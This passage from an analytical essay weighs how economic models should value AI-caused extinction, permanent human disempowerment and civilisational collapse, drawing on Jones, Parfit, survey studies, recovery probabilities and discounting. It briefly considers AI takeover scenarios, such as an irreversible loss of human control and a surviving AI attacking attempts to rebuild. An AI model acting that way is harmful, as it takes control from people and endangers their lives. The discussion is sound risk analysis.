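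The model needs a separate term for long-run value. In his work on safety spending, Jones allows for such a term to cover future generations, but notes that choosing a number for it raises "complicated philosophical issues". In his model, a catastrophe wipes out the whole term. To distinguish extinction, permanent disempowerment and unrecovered collapse, a modeller would also have to decide how much of the term each one preserves.

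Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century ("Surviving") from the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one ("Flourishing"). Comfortable disempowerment could fall under either heading. Someone who thinks it would forfeit almost all of the future's value would count it as a failure to survive, even if nobody died, while someone who thinks the loss would be smaller would count it as surviving with a less valuable future.

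A long-run term can have a very large effect. Suppose that refusing AI and succeeding with it both preserve all of humanity's long-run value, extinction preserves none, and disempowerment with consumption at today's level preserves 1%. The next table shows each catastrophe on its own.

| Long-run value, on the same scale as the 325 | Disempowerment as a share of success | Highest acceptable risk of disempowerment | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
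|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 40% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% | 0.017% | 0.017% |

The disempowered live the same way in all three rows. Their future is close to success when judged by the consumption of the first generations, and society could accept a 40% chance of it, but it is almost as bad as extinction when judged by long-run potential. A dispute over whether such a future is a catastrophe may therefore be a dispute about the planner's values, which evidence about living standards would not settle.

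The very low risks in the last row depend on the assumption that refusing AI would leave the long-run future as good as success would. If success made the long-run future 5% better than refusal would, the acceptable risk of extinction would level off at about 4.8% as the weight on the future increased. Disempowerment would still be nearly as bad as extinction.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes to the other extreme and counts only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. On this view, disempowerment could be almost as good as success if it came with comfort and very long lives. In a note to the online version, he says he had also planned to analyse the impersonal perspective of minimizing existential risk,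 but set it aside to limit the paper's length.

### Reporting the outcomes separately

A third remedy is to leave the outcomes in their own units. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control and does not convert it into money or utility. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if an AI company develops AI at full speed. The chance falls to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, even when that research is only just productive enough to meet the regulator's limits. In exchange, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These numbers depend on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, but readers can decide whether the exchange is worthwhile without agreeing on how much human control is worth.

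The paper includes only one catastrophe, so it doesn't compare a loss of control with extinction. A fuller report would give separate probabilities for extinction, disempowerment and collapse, and some policies would lower one probability while raising another. Suppose a safety measure cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% but raises the risk of disempowerment from 3% to 5%, perhaps by giving a protective AI more authority. The measure is worthwhile only if disempowerment is less than half as bad as extinction. Decision-makers can't settle that from the probabilities alone, but they can see from them which comparison they need to make.

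Separate figures also show how a policy changes the mix of outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that comparisons between interventions should cover the full risk, because preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain. In the worked example, halving the risk of extinction would leave a mix of 25% extinction, 50% disempowerment and 25% collapse. The cutoff for the total risk would then have to be recalculated, rising from 7.6% to 8.8% if the disempowered were comfortable but falling from 3.6% to 3.4% if they were in torment.

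The three remedies suit different purposes. A value for control is enough to estimate what people alive now would pay to avoid disempowerment. Accounting for humanity's potential requires a long-run term. A government whose citizens disagree about how much control and humanity's potential matter would learn most from separate figures, which would let it calculate the best choice under each set of values.

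### When two outcomes are enough

Binary coding does no harm if the probability covers extinction alone and the other catastrophes are too unlikely to affect the decision, or if those catastrophes soon end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues think that permanent disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, but its value depends on how long that takes. At Jones's discount rate, disempowerment at today's consumption is worth 54, which is reasonably close to zero, if extinction follows after 10 years, but 190 if it follows after 50 years and 259 after a century.

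Nor does it matter much if the other catastrophes are worth about as little as extinction for some other reason. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls a strong version of this idea "Dichotomy". Likely futures fall into two clusters, one of very high value and one of almost none, and nothing people do can move the future outside them. The paper considers three arguments for this view:

- Any society that is good enough may keep improving until it is close to the best possible. But an immortal dictator might never care about improving.
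- Value may have a low ceiling that most surviving societies would approach. But there is probably no matching floor, so terrible futures could still differ enormously.
- The best use of resources may be more than a thousand times better than typical uses, so that nearly every other future is almost worthless by comparison. The paper is undecided about this, but notes that rival groups could divide the resources and use only part of them well.

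Even if Dichotomy were true, a modeller would still have to decide which cluster comfortable disempowerment belongs to. If value has a low ceiling, a rich and happy population without control might be close to it, and the modeller should count that future as a success. If the best futures are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, the modeller should group the same future with extinction.

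*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects Dichotomy and gives an example in which relying on it leads to the wrong choice. In the example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make all of future civilization 5% less valuable. If the best future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The government would look better in a model with only survival and extinction, because that model includes the reduction in risk but not the loss of value.

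A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, thought this version of Dichotomy was too easy to attack and found a weaker claim more plausible: most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. If every other catastrophe kept exactly 10% of the value of success, the cutoff would be at most 5.4% instead of 4.9%, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty about the risk. Binary coding would then be a good approximation, provided that futures worse than extinction were also rare. Another commenter doubted that many lives would be worse than death, because people who preferred death could end their lives. This argument offers some reassurance about neglectful rulers, but it doesn't apply to a regime that prevents its victims from dying.

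Good and bad outcomes may also cancel out. Suppose a modeller has no idea how disempowered people would live and considers every value from −300 to 300 equally likely. The average is zero, and the cutoff for the worked example is 4.9%, almost exactly Jones's answer. Someone who assumed that disempowerment is worth zero would therefore make the same choice. Their choices would diverge once evidence favoured one side, or if the worst cases were much worse than −300.

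Finally, the distinction may not affect a decision that isn't close. In the worked example, the cutoff for total risk is 7.6% if disempowerment is comfortable and 3.6% if it is torment. A society should use the AI in both cases if the risk is 1%, and refuse it in both if the risk is 20%. At 5%, it should use the AI if disempowerment would be comfortable and refuse it if it would be torment.

### Whether the extra numbers are only guesses

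Leaving $v$ out of a model still involves a guess about the value of disempowered people's lives, because the model then counts them either as dead or as survivors of a successful AI. This responds to an objection an economist might raise, that nobody knows how a disempowered population would live, so a model with more outcomes only contains more guesses.

Economists also accept guesses elsewhere in these models, such as Jones's invented yearly risks. harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, kept extinction as the only catastrophe and changed how the model values population:

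| Version of the model | Accepted risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Jones's original | 30% |
| AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year | 52% |
| The same, with utility rising as the logarithm of population | 36% |
| The same, with stronger aversion to population risk | 8% |

The accepted risk varies more than sixfold, while moving from comfort to torment in the worked example changes the cutoff by a factor of about two. The model is therefore already imprecise before a value for disempowerment is added.

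A single new cutoff, such as 7.6%, would indeed look more exact than it is. Modellers can avoid this by using ranges, as Jones does for safety spending when he varies the value of life from half to one and a half times his central figure. They can also calculate how much value a catastrophe would have to preserve for the AI to be worth using. If the total risk is 10%, Jones's planner should use the AI only if the average catastrophe keeps more than 51% of the value of success. People who can't agree on an exact percentage may still agree on whether it is above or below 51%.

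harsimony raises the same objection against the whole exercise, asking what use a model is when facts about the world after AI are "fundamentally unknowable". The post's answer is that explicit models let people compare approaches, reject those that seem too risky and find out which uncertainties matter most. By that standard, the value of disempowerment deserves a place in the model, because a planner who faced a 5% risk would have to know it before deciding.

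## When a near-total loss can be counted as extinction

In the worked example, the survivors of a collapse stayed poor forever. If their descendants might rebuild, most of what is at stake comes after the recovery, and a modeller who allows only two outcomes has to decide whether to count such a collapse as extinction or survival. The usual starting point is Derek Parfit's comparison, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the loss in going from 99% dead to 100% was "very much greater" than the loss in going from peace to 99%, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

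### The premises of Parfit's argument

The argument, which Bostrom quotes, depends on four premises:

1. The earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.
2. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, so nearly all of its history may still be to come. If the whole history lasted a day, the part so far would take up a fraction of a second.
3. That future would be good on the whole, and losing it would be bad even though the people who would have lived in it do not exist yet.
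4. If 1% of people survived the war, their descendants would go on to have most of that future.

In the quoted passage, Parfit states the premises about time and takes those about value and recovery for granted. People can accept the premise about value without being utilitarians. Parfit also considered the view that science, art and moral progress matter most, and that their highest achievements would come in future centuries.

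Bostrom gives a rough estimate of how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people could live on earth sustainably for a billion years, there would be 10<sup>16</sup> lives of about a century each. A war that killed 99% of today's 8 billion people would cause about 7.9 billion deaths, and killing the survivors too would add only 80 million. But if the survivors were certain to recover, killing them would also prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, more than a million times the war's death toll.

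Parfit's conclusion fails if recovery is unlikely. Suppose survivors have a 30% chance of recovering. A war that kills 99% of people then destroys 70% of the expected value of the long-run future, and killing the survivors destroys the remaining 30%. Even someone who cared only about the long run should then consider the war the greater loss. Parfit's conclusion requires a recovery probability above 50%, however long and good the future might be. For killing the survivors to be ten times as bad as the war, the probability has to be about 91%.

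### How people judge the comparison

Parfit correctly predicted how most people would answer his question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of it to members of the British and American public and to Oxford students. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", did not specify the cause of the deaths, and lowered the toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which was worse, the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the step from 80% dead to extinction.

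Some participants saw a different version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth promised that humanity, if it survived, would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows the share who thought that the step from 80% to 100% was worse:

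| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterilization versions support this, since people presumably feel less for zebras and nobody dies in a mass sterilization. However, the increase among Americans in the sterilization version was not statistically significant. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

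The experiments are weaker evidence of what people believe about recovery. The plain question did not mention it, so a participant who doubted that humanity would recover had good reason to disagree with Parfit. The reminder described recovery as possible, while the utopia version described it as certain. Schubert and colleagues attribute the difference in answers between those two versions to the quality of the future, but some of it may come from the guarantee of recovery. An experiment that varied only the chance of recovery could separate the two effects. The description of utopia may also have hinted at the expected answer, but about a quarter of the British participants who read it still thought the deaths of the first 80% were the greater loss.

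More recent surveys suggest that people care about humanity's survival without putting it above everything else. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two-thirds of Americans and 70% of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. But when Americans ranked eight social issues, they put extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American thought extinction had a 5% chance of happening this century, and that the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to become society's top priority. The surveys did not ask about catastrophes that leave survivors.

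### The cost of a collapse in the long run

To measure a collapse against extinction, set the value of humanity's future at 1 if there is no catastrophe and 0 if everyone dies. Let $r$ be the probability of recovery after a collapse and $q$ the value of the recovered future as a share of the original. If a future without recovery is worth nothing, the expected value after a collapse is $rq$. The collapse therefore costs

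$$1 - rq$$

of what extinction costs. The next table applies this rule to four recovery probabilities:

| Recovery probability | Cost if the recovered future is as good as the original | Cost if it is 10% less valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.01% of extinction | 10% |
| 97% | 3% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% |

The two highest probabilities of recovery are the ends of the range that Rodriguez calculated and no longer endorses. If the probability is 97% and the recovered future is as good as the original, a model that treats the collapse as extinction exaggerates the long-run loss 33-fold. At 10%, it exaggerates the loss by a ninth. An AI that survived the collapse could lower the probability to near the bottom of the table by continuing to attack people's attempts to rebuild.

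Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war imply a fairly high chance of recovery. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. By these figures, humanity would keep most of its potential after about 98% of such wars. But many of them would kill far fewer than 99% of people, so the figure is probably too optimistic for Parfit's case.

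If recovery is very likely, the quality of the recovered civilization matters more than the exact probability of recovery. When that probability is 99.99%, making the recovered future 10% worse increases the expected loss from the collapse about a thousandfold. People confident of recovery should worry most about the values and institutions that survivors would rebuild. The recovered future could also be better than the future without a collapse, perhaps because the survivors had learned to be careful. Under the rule, the collapse might then count as a gain, because the people who died are given no weight.

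Assuming that an unrecovered world is worth nothing ignores the good lives that hundreds of millions of farmers could have there. However, they would have no technology to protect them from natural extinction. If the risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, the upper limit that Rodriguez used, they would last 870,000 years on average. That is less than a thousandth of the billion years in Parfit's argument. The assumption is less reasonable for someone who doubts that an advanced civilization would last much longer than the farmers would.

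The rule also shows which collapses count as existential catastrophes. Under Greaves's proposed condition, a collapse qualifies if $rq$ is below 50% when the threshold is a 50% loss, or below 10% when it is a 90% loss. Ord's definition, quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, allows for "some remote chance of recovery" but requires that very little of humanity's potential remains. Ord leaves the thresholds vague, but this wording suggests that a collapse with an even chance of recovery would not qualify.

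### Repeated collapse

A civilization that recovers from collapse could collapse again. That risk makes the first collapse worse relative to extinction only if later civilizations have worse prospects than today's.

Let $W$ be the chance that today's civilization eventually achieves lasting success, perhaps after several collapses. If every new attempt has the same odds, a civilization that recovers also has a chance $W$. Since recovery has probability $r$, the chance of success just after a collapse is $rW$. A collapse therefore lowers the chance of success by $W - rW$, while extinction lowers it by $W$. The loss from a collapse is a fraction $1-r$ of the loss from extinction, the same as if civilization could collapse only once.

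For example, suppose that each attempt has a 60% chance of lasting success, a 10% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of collapse. Then

$$W = 0.6 + 0.3\,rW$$

Today's civilization has about an 85% chance of eventual success if the probability of recovering from a collapse is 97%, and a 71% chance if it is 50%. Poor prospects of recovery make the present world less secure, but a collapse is still 3% as bad as extinction in the first case and 50% as bad in the second.

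Later attempts might well have worse odds, since each civilization uses up some of the fuel and minerals that are easiest to reach. Suppose that the chance of lasting success is 0.8 today and would be 0.6 for a recovered civilization. The recovered future is then worth three-quarters of the original, and a recovery probability of 97% gives a cost of

$$1 - 0.97 \times \frac{0.6}{0.8} \approx 27\%$$

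This loss is nine times what it would be if the chances stayed the same. If a second collapse reduced the chances in the same proportion, the combined loss would be 47% of the loss from extinction.

Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, begins a series of forum posts that replaces the label "unrecoverable" with probabilities of this kind. The series asks how likely civilization is to settle other star systems eventually, on the assumption that nearly all the value of the future depends on doing so. It gives three reasons for dropping the label:

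- "Recovery" can mean anything from regaining industry to starting a space programme, and survivors who reinvented the iPhone might still never reach the stars.
- There is no natural boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable. On some estimates of existential risk, humanity's prospects are already so poor that the present world might qualify as unrecoverable.
- A permanent collapse is bad mainly because people stuck on earth would die out much sooner than they could have, so it amounts to early extinction.

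The series includes a calculator in which civilization moves between levels of technology, with a probability for each move. One early set of inputs, which the author warned against taking too seriously, gave these results:

| State of civilization | Chance of settling other star systems | Cost of falling to this state, as a share of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 52% | – |
| Preindustrial | 23% | 56% |
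| Early industrial | 27% | 48% |
| Back to modern technology after a collapse | 28% | 47% |

The last row shows that even if survivors were certain to return to today's level of technology, the loss from the collapse would be almost half the loss from extinction, because their later prospects would be so much worse. The inputs imply that a preindustrial society would have about an 82% chance of regaining modern technology. If it then had the same prospects as today's civilization, the loss from the collapse would be only 18% of the loss from extinction.

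Probabilities are more useful than the label for setting priorities. For example, if a nuclear war would destroy 51% as much expected value as extinction, someone twice as likely to prevent the war as to prevent extinction should work on preventing war. The approach also applies to small setbacks. Suppose a depression that delays technology by ten years adds a 2% chance of a major collapse, and that such a collapse would reduce humanity's chance of success by a fifth. The depression then reduces the expected value of the future by 0.4%.

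The third reason for abandoning the label is weaker, because not every permanent loss ends in early extinction. The series concedes that a totalitarian government could rule the universe until the end, and its calculators are designed to leave out how well people would live. The approach therefore suits collapse better than value lock-in. Using probabilities also doesn't remove the need to explain why recovery would fail, since someone who enters a 10% chance of recovery needs much the same explanation as someone who calls the collapse unrecoverable.

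The inputs are also largely guesses. In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) argues that used-up resources might dramatically reduce the chance of a flourishing future after a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Arepo admits in the comments that the earlier model was too simple to compare the loss from such catastrophes with the loss from AI. The series has nonetheless shown that a high chance of regaining industry does not make a collapse a small loss unless recovered civilizations also have prospects close to today's.

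### Counting only people alive today

Someone who counts only the people alive when a catastrophe strikes would reject Parfit's conclusion. If 99% of them die, the loss is about 99% of the loss from extinction, or slightly more because the survivors would have worse lives. The chance that their distant descendants rebuild civilization makes no difference.

Jones reaches the same result by treating risks to humanity like risks to individuals. For the planner in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is exactly as bad as an outcome in which "10% of the population dies each period", since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. By the same reasoning, a disaster certain to kill 99% of people is as bad as a 99% chance of extinction.

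Valuing future generations more highly would not change this in Jones's second model. Welfare is proportional to the initial population, which then grows at a fixed rate. If 99% of people died and the survivors' consumption stayed the same, the population at every later date would be 99% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Welfare would therefore fall by exactly 99% at any discount rate that keeps total welfare finite. Including the value of recovery would require a model in which the population could catch up.

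Shulman and Thornley show that governments have good reason to prevent catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a package that includes vaccine development, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even if a life is worth only $7 million and benefits lose 7% of their value for each year of delay, the package is worth $646 billion to Americans. About 80% of that value goes to Americans alive today.

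This calculation does not use a probability of recovery. If the catastrophe killed 99% of people instead of 5 billion, the benefit would rise to about $1.15 trillion. If it killed everyone, the benefit would be about $1.16 trillion. In this kind of analysis, treating a 99% loss as extinction would overstate the benefit by only about 1%.

Counting a near-total loss as extinction works for assessing measures that prevent catastrophes, but not those that help survivors rebuild. A refuge that raised the probability of recovery from 50% to 60% would reduce the expected long-run loss in a collapse from 50% to 40% of the loss in extinction, but would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call such refuges "pure longtermist goods" and think governments should fund them when citizens are willing to pay. They argue that a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations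 would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens and lose their support. The survey answers about progress and future generations suggest that many people might pay something for a refuge, though perhaps not much.

### What discounting does to recovery

Discounting can make a collapse equivalent to extinction even in a model that counts future people and lets civilization recover fully. At Jones's effective rate of 2% a year, welfare 100 years away counts 13.5% as much as the same welfare today, and welfare 1,000 years away counts about two billionths as much.

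The next table assumes that recovery is certain and complete, and that the years before it are worth nothing. It shows how much of the future's value survives the collapse if yearly welfare would otherwise have been constant:

| Discount rate | Recovery after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 13.5% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
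| 0.01% a year | 99% | 90% | 61% |

At a 2% discount rate, the loss from a collapse that lasts a century is 86% as large as the loss from extinction, even if recovery is certain. If recovery takes 1,000 years, a modeller would get practically the same result with a 10% chance of recovery as with a 99.99% chance. Under Jehn's estimate of 5,000 years and most of Rodriguez's range, recovery would come far too late to affect the result at this rate.

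This equivalence holds because discounting makes extinction less bad. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the first century accounts for about 86% of the present value of a constant future, so losing everything is only slightly worse than losing the next hundred years.

Whether that is reasonable depends on the reason for discounting. Discounting out of impatience means treating people born after the recovery as less important because they live later, which Leigh and many philosophers reject. The chance that humanity will die out before the benefits arrive is a good reason to discount. But survivors living in villages could not build engineered viruses or advanced AI, so applying today's technological risks to a long collapse would overstate the danger. If natural extinction were the only threat, at 1 in 870,000 a year, a 1,000-year wait would reduce the value of recovery by only about 0.1%.

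### How much the long run is worth

Parfit's argument also requires the expected future to be long. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that high estimates of existential risk imply a short one. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value $v$ and the same risk of extinction $h$. The expected value of the future is then

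$$v\,\frac{1-h}{h}$$

The model counts every existential catastrophe as extinction, so it has the same two outcomes as the economic models. If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, compared with almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1%.

A short future gives the people alive now a larger share of the total. If that share is $w$, a collapse that kills 99% of them costs

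$$0.99\,w + (1-w)(1-rq)$$

of what extinction costs. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average. In a future worth 400 years, $w$ is about 10%. If recovery has a probability of 97% and the recovered future is as good as the original, the collapse costs 13% of extinction, compared with 3% for someone who looks only at a very long future. Parfit would still be right that killing the last 1% is the greater loss, but by a factor of about seven instead of 32.

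The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that today's high risk is temporary, in which case the future could be much longer. Thorstad calculates that if the risk stays at 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life, but the same reduction is worth only a tenth of a century if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries.

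The timing of a collapse also matters if the danger is temporary. A civilization that collapses at the start of the two dangerous centuries and then recovers faces the same danger as before and has lost only time. If the collapse comes just before civilization reaches safety, its successors have to get through the whole period again, with a 64% chance of success. With a 97% probability of recovery, the expected loss from a collapse at that moment is 38% of the loss from extinction.

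Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. If new technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous. He thinks hopes that humanity will grow wiser lack detail, and that settling other planets would protect people mainly from natural disasters, which cause little of the risk. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids from the earth could steer one towards it.

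He regards the existential risk Kuznets curve as probably the best argument for a safer future, but objects that the risk in the 2020 version of the model comes from consumption, when the main danger comes from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version partly addresses this objection because new technology can raise the risk in it. It does not address his concern that real governments may spend far less on safety than an ideal planner would.

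### Which views justify counting a collapse as extinction

Suppose a modeller is willing to count a collapse that kills 99% of people as extinction if the loss is at least 90% of the loss from extinction. The highest recovery probability that meets this condition depends on how the modeller values the future. Except where noted in the table, the recovered future is as good as the original.

| What counts | Recovery probability at which the collapse can count as extinction | Cost of the collapse if the recovery probability is 97% |
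|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | Any | 99% of extinction |
| All generations, discounted at 2% a year, with recovery after 1,000 years | Any | Practically 100% |
| The same, with recovery after 100 years | 74% or less | 87% |
| People alive now and the long run, in equal parts | 19% or less | 51% |
| A future worth only four centuries, a tenth of it belonging to people alive now | 11% or less | 13% |
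| Only the long run, if the chance of lasting success falls from 0.8 to 0.6 | 13% or less | 27% |
| Only the long run, if later attempts have the same odds | 10% or less | 3% |
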